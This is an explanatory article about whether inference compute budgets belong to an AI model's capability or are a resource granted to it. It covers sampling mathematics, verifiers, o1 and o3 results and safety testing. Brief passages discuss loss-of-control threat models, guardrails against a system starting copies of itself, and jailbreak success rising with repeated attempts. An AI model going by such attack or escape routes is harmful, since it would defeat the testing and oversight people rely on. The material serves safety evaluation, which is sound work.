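# Inference compute budgets: part of an AI model's capability, or a resource granted to it?

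## What a compute budget is, and two ways to classify it

An inference compute budget is a limit on how much computation a trained AI model may use on one task. People state it in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word), attempts, time or money. The size of the budget can greatly change the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the longest hacking exercise that one recent model could complete four times out of five, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per exercise and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, were the same in both cases.

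One way to describe this result is that the model was capable of four-hour exercises all along, but tests on the smaller budget didn't show it. Another is that the model did more because it received an extra resource, as a worker might with a better tool. The distinction matters most for safety testing. If a model fails to do something dangerous at one budget, the tester needs to know how well that result predicts what the same model would do with a budget a thousand times larger.

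### How a model spends its budget

A language model writes one token at a time, and every token takes some computation, so the simplest way to use more computation is to write more tokens. Developers now train "reasoning models" to make use of this by writing intermediate working, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. In these tokens, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides from 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown puts the working time of OpenAI's o1 at seconds, its successor o3 at minutes, and current set-ups that run a model in a loop at days or weeks.

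Many tasks also need tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the output, which uses compute too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, therefore counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards a single total. That total grows quickly because the model rereads the record of the run at each step. Rereading a 100,000-token record a hundred times comes to ten million tokens, even if the model writes only a few lines each time.

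Long runs are also limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. A run that fills the window has to stop, however much budget remains. Compaction avoids this by having the model replace the full record of its earlier work with a summary, so the run can continue. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. They also let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. To stop it from repeating itself, they had a second model end the run after three or more consecutive submissions with the same meaning.

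All of this is serial compute, meaning one long run in which each step builds on the steps before. In parallel compute, the operator starts many separate runs on the same task and combines the results. One way to combine them is a majority vote. According to Brown's slides, Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark of competition problems when the most common answer among many samples counted as its answer. The gain flattened out before 100 samples. Another way is to check the answers with a verifier, such as a unit test or a proof checker, which can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and keep an answer that passes.

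In a serial run, each step has to wait for the one before, so time eventually becomes the limit. Parallel runs finish sooner but, as Brown notes, get less out of each unit of compute. McFadyen and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute and found that splitting it across several shorter runs helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks. It helped least on tasks where the model works inside a persistent computer environment, probably because every new run has to rebuild what the previous one had set up.

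### Who sets the limits

Several parties set limits on the same run, and the tightest limit determines how far the run can go. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets the size of the context window and decides which levels of reasoning effort to offer. Training also influences how long the model works before it settles on an answer.

The deployer, who builds the model into a product or a test, adds limits of its own. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from March 2026, lists caps on steps, tokens, time and spending as the usual kinds. In a safety test, the evaluator acts as the deployer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens for each call to the model and, separately, a total of 5 to 30 million tokens for each run on their five main benchmarks. Even with a very large total, a model may have little room to reason at any single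 step. Their totals were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults for such benchmarks. Large budgets need not be expensive for a single task, and the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one.

Users can also influence the budget by choosing a higher effort setting, asking the same question again or paying for a more generous subscription. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on inference compute, noted in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had introduced a tier that cost ten times as much as its ordinary one. He expected more such tiers as companies spent more compute on each answer.

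### How to read a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. Evaluators do not need a separate experiment for every budget. They can run the model once at a large budget, note the point at which each run succeeded, and work out what a smaller limit would have cut off. In the version that McFadyen and colleagues use, s is the score that a run finally earns, κ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score, and N is the number of runs. The height of the curve at budget t is then

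score(t) = (1/N) × the sum of s over all runs with κ ≤ t.

For pass/fail tasks, this is the share of runs that succeed within t tokens.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was steepest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Someone without a verifier would not always know which submission to keep, so part of the success shown by such a curve is due to the verifier.

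The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiply the budget by equal factors. Suppose, for example, that a model scores 20% with one million tokens and gains five percentage points with each doubling of the budget.

| Budget (million tokens) | Score | Extra tokens for the last 5 points (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 30% | 2 |
| 8 | 35% | 4 |
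| 16 | 40% | 8 |
| 32 | 45% | 16 |
| 64 | 50% | 32 |

These scores lie on a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis they flatten, because each further five points takes twice as many tokens as the previous five. If the pattern held, raising the budget a thousandfold from one million tokens (almost ten doublings) would raise the score from 20% to about 70%, so a tester who stopped at one million tokens would have missed most of the performance the model could reach. The pattern must eventually break, since no score can exceed 100%.

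The example resembles real data. In its March 2026 post, AISI reported that the success rate on its hacking tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the token budget. It warned that its samples were too small to estimate the rates precisely and that results might differ in other fields.

The right-hand end of a curve deserves the most attention because it shows whether the score has reached a plateau. If the curve is still rising there, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau by taking the gain between half the maximum budget and the full budget and dividing it by log₁₀(2), which gives points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below one point as a plateau. The invented model gains 16.6 points per tenfold increase, far above that threshold.

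Measuring the gain per tenfold increase in budget helps avoid mistaking a small step for a plateau. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, raising the budget from about 7.3 million tokens to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average, but that is a rate of roughly nine points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. A cap on steps or a timeout can also flatten a curve when a larger token budget would still help.

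### Capability and affordance in Apollo Research's framework

The two descriptions of AISI's result correspond to two technical words, capability and affordance. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, gave both fairly exact meanings in 2023, about a year before OpenAI released o1. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, wanted to help auditors trace how an AI system comes to affect the world. By a system they mean the model together with its standing instructions and any database it draws on. A system's affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has available, such as access to the internet. Its capabilities come in three sets:

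- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances. A chatbot whose weights sit unused in storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has none, and a model without an internet connection cannot browse the web even if it would know how.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from where it stands. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse its way to an online calculator.

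Changing a system's affordances changes its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if its weights haven't changed.

It is not entirely clear whether a compute budget is an affordance in this sense. Sharkey and colleagues say that a system's affordances depend on how widely people distribute it, which tools and interfaces it can use, whether it trains on live interaction, and what guardrails surround it. Inference compute is not among them. They do use the term "effective compute", but for the computation that goes into training, which they treat as a source of absolute capabilities.

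But some of their examples come close. They call root access to a supercomputing cluster an excessive affordance. They suggest guardrails that would make a system ask a person before it spends money or starts new copies of itself, and new copies are a form of parallel compute. Even the stored chatbot example points the same way, since the chatbot lacks someone to load and run it. If having no inference compute at all counts as a missing affordance, it would be odd to treat a small amount differently.

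The hardest case to classify is written reasoning, which uses so much inference compute. Sharkey and colleagues say that prompting a model to reason step by step makes the system more capable, and they class prompts as part of the system. But in their discussion of guardrails, which is about affordances, they suggest blocking such prompts to limit what a system can do. This inconsistency was small in 2023, but it now concerns a much larger share of what models do.

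Treating compute as an affordance also creates a problem for the idea of absolute capability. Absolute capabilities cover any hypothetical affordances, which would then include absurdly large amounts of compute. Given a verifier and unlimited attempts, a program that prints random characters would eventually print a correct proof of any theorem that has one, but nobody would call it good at mathematics. Sharkey and colleagues exclude the random output of untrained systems, which deals with this extreme case, but they don't specify a budget at which a trained model's lucky successes stop counting as capabilities.

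Later writers have not agreed on where capabilities end and affordances begin. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, keep the 2023 definition and give permission to run code as an example of an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a proposal for governing AI agents, classifies running code as a capability and the system's components and design as affordances. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That leaves open how long the system may try, which is the point in dispute.

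### Three answers

On one view, compute is a resource that somebody grants to a model. The weights stay the same whatever the budget, and whoever supplies the compute can withdraw it. Ord's comparison in the 80,000 Hours interview fits this view. He likens pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to sending an employee through school and university. Inference is like giving that employee more time on the job, say 100 or 1,000 minutes for a client's report instead of ten. The report improves, but the employee is no better educated. Ord adds that the two differ as a stock differs from a flow. A developer pays for most of the schooling once, while somebody pays for the extra time at every use. On this view, a large increase in budget resembles a new internet connection, and Apollo's rule about auditing wider affordances would naturally extend to it.

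The weak point of the resource view is that extra compute does not help all models equally. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from the same increase in budget, so the gain must depend partly on the model. Ord's own wording allows for this, since he describes the extra compute as scaling up a model's "System 2 abilities", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought.

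A second answer, based on that difference, is that a model's capability includes whatever it would do with any budget someone could realistically supply. Stix and colleagues come close to this when they refer to a system's ability when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced" (elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model in a test). Their phrase sets no upper limit on the budget, whereas "realistically" does, which excludes the random-character prover. But what is realistic depends on who is paying, and it changes over time. A government may easily afford a sum that a hobbyist cannot, and as the price of a token falls, a model whose weights never change would become more capable by this definition.

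The remaining answer is that capability is a function of budget, so a claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it names a budget. AISI takes this position in its July briefing, and McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to report curves instead of single scores. Brown agrees, arguing in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that single numbers hide trends that matter for safety. But each model has many curves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, allowing repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned after each attempt whether they were right, and 9.3 points when they did not. A curve means little unless its author also states the feedback, the tools and the split between serial and parallel compute. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release must still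 pick a point on the curve, and so must judge what budget is realistic.

The choice between these answers affects the argument that the first critical use of a dangerous AI may allow no second try. The argument depends on some failures being permanent, and Stix and colleagues note that several definitions of "loss of control" include the absence of any clear path to regaining it. If compute is a granted resource, the critical moment may come long after training and testing, when somebody gives a familiar model a much larger budget, and a careful operator could raise the budget in small steps. If capability already includes what the model would do with that budget, the danger was present when training ended, and a test with a small budget missed it. If capability is a function of budget, the important facts are the largest budget the testers tried and whether capability was still rising at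 that point. Any large increase beyond the tested budgets is to some degree a first try, even with a model that people have used for months.

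## Best-of-n sampling: many attempts by one model

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of parallel compute, an operator runs a model n separate times on the same task and keeps the best attempt. The attempts differ because the software running the model picks each token partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. Any gain over a single attempt comes from the extra runs and the method used to choose among them.

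Best-of-n sampling predates reasoning models. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts across several fields in *Large Language Monkeys*.

### The 2024 experiment

The experiment used five benchmarks. The team drew 128 math word problems each from GSM8K (primary-school level) and MATH (high-school competition level). MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker accepts or rejects proofs mechanically. CodeContests consists of programming problems with hidden test cases. In SWE-bench Lite, the model has to repair a project's code based on real bug reports from GitHub.

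On the first four benchmarks, Meta's Llama-3 models made 10,000 attempts at every problem. On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt was a whole session of searching and editing files, so the team made only 250 attempts per problem, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. The main measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. Some weak models gained far more in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts. But the eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

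The SWE-bench Lite figure is a valid measure of coverage, but it isn't directly comparable with the 43% system's score. The tests that score the benchmark were also used to select the best of the 250 attempts, while the 43% system had to submit a single answer. In addition, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same code, so some successes may have been luck. Removing those problems barely changed the results.

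### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and since the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%.

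This formula describes one problem, for which the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with n. Across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that average coverage often follows a much slower power law, roughly −log(coverage) = a × n^(−b), where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. The improvement is slower because a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty.

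Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems do follow the exponential formula. The slow average comes from a small number of very hard problems. An invented benchmark with four equally large groups of problems illustrates the effect:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average coverage |
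|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved as the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold. The average rises steadily because the model starts solving a harder group as it finishes an easier one. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A benchmark with a larger share of almost impossible problems has a smaller b and slower gains.

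Forecasts that ignore this spread in solve rates across problems are far too high. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reused the 2024 data and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Using the measured rate for each problem, the expected figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

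Safety testers can easily miss a low success rate. A model with p = 0.001 on a dangerous task will fail 100 test attempts in a row about 90% of the time, so a tester can't distinguish it from a model with p = 0. But an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts will probably succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. For most of the models, the attackers' average success rate rose with the number of tries according to a power law.

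They also propose a way to forecast success at large n from a smaller sample, by fitting a distribution to the problems' success rates, including those too low to measure. On synthetic data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting a line to the curve. A follow-up, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), found that the fit could put too much weight on very hard problems. In a safety test, that error would lead testers to underestimate the danger at large budgets.

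### The verifier as a second grant

The formula counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, but the operator still needs a verifier to find the right attempt. The verifier can contribute more than the compute does. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has p = 0.001 on every question. With 3,000 guesses per question and the answer key as its verifier, it would "solve" about 95% of the competition, but all the information about which answers are right would come from the key. A proof checker supplies much less information, since it contains the rules of proof but no proofs.

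The coverage figures for GSM8K and MATH also depend on an answer key. To check for lucky successes, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90%. An earlier Google paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), was less reassuring about harder problems. A mid-sized version of its model, Minerva, scored 84.5% on MATH if any of 256 answers counted. Among the problems counted as solved because of a single correct answer, the team estimated that 30% had faulty reasoning, and it put the corrected score above 68%.

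Most real verifiers make mistakes, and these put a ceiling on what more attempts can achieve. In Iyengar's formula, a verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the operator submits one accepted answer at random. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a right answer after n attempts is then

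(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n),

which can never exceed a/s. Take p = 0.001 again, with a verifier that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are so common that they make up most of what it accepts, and the ceiling is about 9%, however large the budget. Reducing the false acceptances to 0.01% raises the ceiling to about 91%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds evidence from human experts who rechecked accepted answers. The more attempts a model had needed before one passed, the more often that answer was wrong.

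A model can also act as its own verifier. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports that checking its own samples raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on popular benchmarks. The verifier is then no longer a separately granted resource, because it runs on the same weights and draws on the same budget. It is also less reliable than a proof checker. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems were judged correct by at least six of eight models.

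Whether an attacker has a good verifier depends on the task. A hacker can check an attempt with almost no effort, since a break-in either works or fails. Someone using a model's instructions to make a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to check each candidate. A best-of-n score with a perfect verifier is therefore a better guide to the risk from hacking than to the risk from pathogens.

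### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no verifier. Minerva gained almost 17 points on MATH by voting over 64 answers per problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that a question can be answered wrongly in many ways but usually correctly in very few, so right answers tend to coincide. The method works only if answers can match exactly, so it suits numbers but not computer programs, which can differ in every line and still do the same thing.

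Voting soon stops helping much. On MATH, 64 votes gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy it reached with many more. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a separate scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

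A vote only estimates which answer the model gives most often. Once that estimate has settled, rare correct answers can't change the outcome. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the chance that the vote is right falls towards zero as the number of votes grows.

Voting therefore has a limit that depends on the model, its prompt and its sampling settings, but not on the budget. A tester can get close to this limit with about 100 samples, and could reasonably report it as a property of the model. Best-of-n with a perfect verifier has no comparable limit, since with enough samples it solves every problem with p above zero.

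### More attempts or longer reasoning

An operator can also spend the budget having the model repeatedly revise one answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two approaches on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise answers. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 single attempts.

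A chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, where the first answer was usually close, while a mixture of fresh starts and revisions worked better on harder ones. Choosing the mixture by difficulty beat ordinary best-of-n with up to four times less compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. The comparison leaves out the compute used to measure difficulty, which in this set-up was much larger than the saving. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones at the next step, so a vote or verifier still had to choose among the versions.

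On the hardest questions, no method made much progress, and more training was a better use of compute. Snell and colleagues conclude that extra inference compute can replace training on questions "within a model's capabilities" but probably not on those outside them. This wording implies that training fixes the boundary of a model's capabilities. But they draw that boundary using the success rate on single attempts, which is a score at one inference budget, and their searches stopped at 256 attempts.

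Newer results suggest that the best split between separate attempts and revision depends on what the model has learned to do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model to write programs, check them and revise them. They tested it on 456 hard contest problems, where a single answer took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated revision reached about 49% and separate attempts about 45%. Revision levelled off near 55% at around 500,000 tokens. Running 16 chains of revisions in parallel raised the score to 61% and used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

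Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on mathematics and programming questions, where separate attempts beat revision for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that saw their previous answers reasoned less and often repeated the same solution, sometimes word for word. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared the methods differently. Gu and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of answers, so the revising models used fewer tokens, while Zhang and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens and had trained their model to revise.

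### Unlimited attempts, and none at all

Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage, as would a program that prints random characters. If "can do" means "would do with enough compute", the phrase no longer distinguishes one system from another.

This argument depends heavily on the number of attempts being unlimited. There are 27^100, or about 1.4 × 10^143, possible 100-character answers using 26 letters and a space. If only one is right, a random generator needs that many attempts for a 63% chance of finding it. A billion computers, each trying a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, would have made about 4 × 10^35 attempts, with about a 3 in 10^108 chance of success. Even if a trillion different answers were right, the chance would be only about 3 in 10^96.

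A language model with p = 0.001 on the same task needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Training accounts for 140 of the 143 orders of magnitude between a random string's chance of success and a reliable answer's, and the extra attempts account for the other three. This supports placing most of the capability in the weights, although a single attempt would still almost always fail.

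At the opposite extreme, the budget is zero. Every model is then like the stored chatbot, and the best does no better than the worst. Models perform differently only between these extremes, so anyone who compares them is assuming some budget, often a single attempt at the default settings.

Defining capability by "a budget someone could realistically supply" avoids both extremes. It rules out the random generator, and it allows at least one attempt, since anyone who uses a model pays for one. The definition is less helpful for budgets in between. DeepSeek's attempts on SWE-bench Lite cost 0.72 cents each, so 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per bug. Almost anyone could pay that, so the model's 56% coverage with 250 attempts is a fairer figure than its 15.9% with one. But a company could pay $1,800 per bug for 250,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues' data stop at 250, so they don't show how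 many bugs the model would solve at that budget.

The choice of budget can change whether one model counts as more capable than another. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of their model from successive stages of training. Training it to check programs helped only at small budgets. It raised the success rate on one attempt from about 20% to 26%, but with 256 attempts and a perfect verifier, both versions solved between 57% and 59% of the problems. Further training in writing programs helped at large budgets too, raising the success rate to 38% on one attempt and 73% on 256.

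A realistic budget should also include a realistic way to pick the correct answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, someone with the answer key could have found a correct answer to 98% of the problems. Majority voting would have got little more than 40% right.

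## OpenAI's o1 and o3: accuracy against thinking time

In best-of-n sampling, the operator chooses how many attempts the model makes, and each is about as long as its ordinary answer. OpenAI's o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, had learned in training to write much longer answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts that researchers still argue about, because they present training and inference as two ways to reach the same accuracy.

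### The two o1 charts

Both charts plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, when the model answers each question once. The first chart's horizontal axis shows the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, training in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The second chart's horizontal axis shows the compute o1 used to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and the points on both charts rise in a roughly straight line.

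OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord estimated the slopes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes his estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with training compute. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 points for inference compute and about 17 for training compute.

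A hundredfold increase in compute probably represents very different amounts of money on the two charts. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* observed that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but not on each answer. The training axis probably leaves out pre-training. Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that the chart would otherwise imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without most of their pre-training.

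OpenAI also gave o1 parallel compute. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per question, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, rose only from 9% to 13% with 64 votes, far below o1's score with a single answer. The two models' compute can't be compared exactly, because o1 also writes more tokens per answer and OpenAI didn't publish how many.

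OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's scoring system acted as the verifier, so part of that gain came from being allowed to check answers against it 200 times as often.

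### Learning to use more tokens

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, started from a model that had only been pre-trained. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and a program rewarded answers for having the right result and the required format, but not for their length.

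Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers to the training questions grew steadily longer. Words associated with rechecking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier problems reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

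One change in the training set-up suggests that the rising length mattered in itself and was not just a side effect of better reasoning. For the first 8,200 steps, DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both answer length and performance jumped, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit. The budget during training therefore affected how the model learned to use a budget afterwards.

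This makes it hard to treat reasoning tokens purely as a resource. At the first training step, the model was already allowed to write 32,768 tokens, but it couldn't do much with them. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% mainly because the weights changed. After this training, a model also adjusts how many tokens it uses, up to the limit. DeepSeek notes that R1, the finished model, writes few tokens for simple tasks and many for complex ones, while majority voting uses the same amount of compute on every question. R1 still sometimes writes far too much about an easy question.

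DeepSeek goes further and concludes that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. If so, most of the capability was there before the model could use it. But a tester who gave the pre-trained model a huge budget might not have found it. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it could not do before "with any amount of test-time compute". Such potential is better described as something a developer can build on, since users cannot reach it by buying more tokens.

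In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord treats training a model to reason better and giving it longer to think as partly interchangeable. According to the Oxford preprint of the essay, 100 times more inference compute improves scores about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The slopes from the o1 charts give a factor nearer 4,000, since a 60-point gain at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes 3.6 tenfold increases. The estimate is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, although later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly agree with it.

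Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. It is much less confident in the exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference, which rests on a few points on charts without numbers and can change with better training methods. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek used. The exchange rate also can't hold at the extremes, or a developer could skip most reinforcement learning and give the model 100 times the tokens instead.

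### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, to test an unreleased version of its next reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that people find easy and language models had found very hard. GPT-4o had reached 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of the same model on the same 100 puzzles, which were not public:

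| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Score | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle (current estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

Dividing the token counts by the number of puzzles and attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. The high setting made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length, so its gain seems to have come from parallel compute, though people often cite this result as evidence that o3 does better when it thinks for longer. Running the attempts in parallel also explains why 172 times the compute took only about 11 times as long. OpenAI didn't say how it turned 1,024 attempts into an answer, and ARC Prize guessed that some kind of evaluator model was guiding a search.

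The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Accuracy rose about five points per tenfold increase in compute, far less than the 30 on the o1 chart, though the two tests are different and scores usually rise more slowly near the top. Two compute settings are too few to show where accuracy might plateau. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, o3 failed about 9% at the high setting, including some that people find easy.

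François Chollet, the benchmark's creator and a co-founder of ARC Prize, credited the results more to the model than to the budget. He wrote that nobody could get them by giving GPT-4 more compute. He doesn't report trying this, but the earlier evidence from GPT-4o and from DeepSeek's training makes the claim plausible. This version of o3 had help specific to the benchmark, though, because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

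#### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed prices from other models, and it has changed them twice. Programmer Simon Willison's December 2024 blog post, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave the first figure as $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the low setting, or about $17 each. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. That raised the cost per puzzle to around $200 at the low setting, as Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported, and to roughly $34,000 at the high setting. In December 2025, it adopted the price of o3-pro, a higher-compute version of o3, at $80 per million tokens, which produced the current figures of $26 and $4,560. One row of the table, for the public puzzles at the low setting, still seems to use the old price.

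ARC Prize's public leaderboard only accepts systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At the March 2025 price, the low-compute run on 100 puzzles, whose score ARC Prize had announced as first place, would have cost about $20,000 and been over the limit, even though the run had not changed. Anyone who defines capability by a realistic budget in dollars will have the same problem whenever a price changes. Tokens are a more stable unit, though they leave out the cost of each token.

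#### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize rejected the result because easy puzzles tended to finish first, so accuracy on finished runs alone would have overstated the model's performance.

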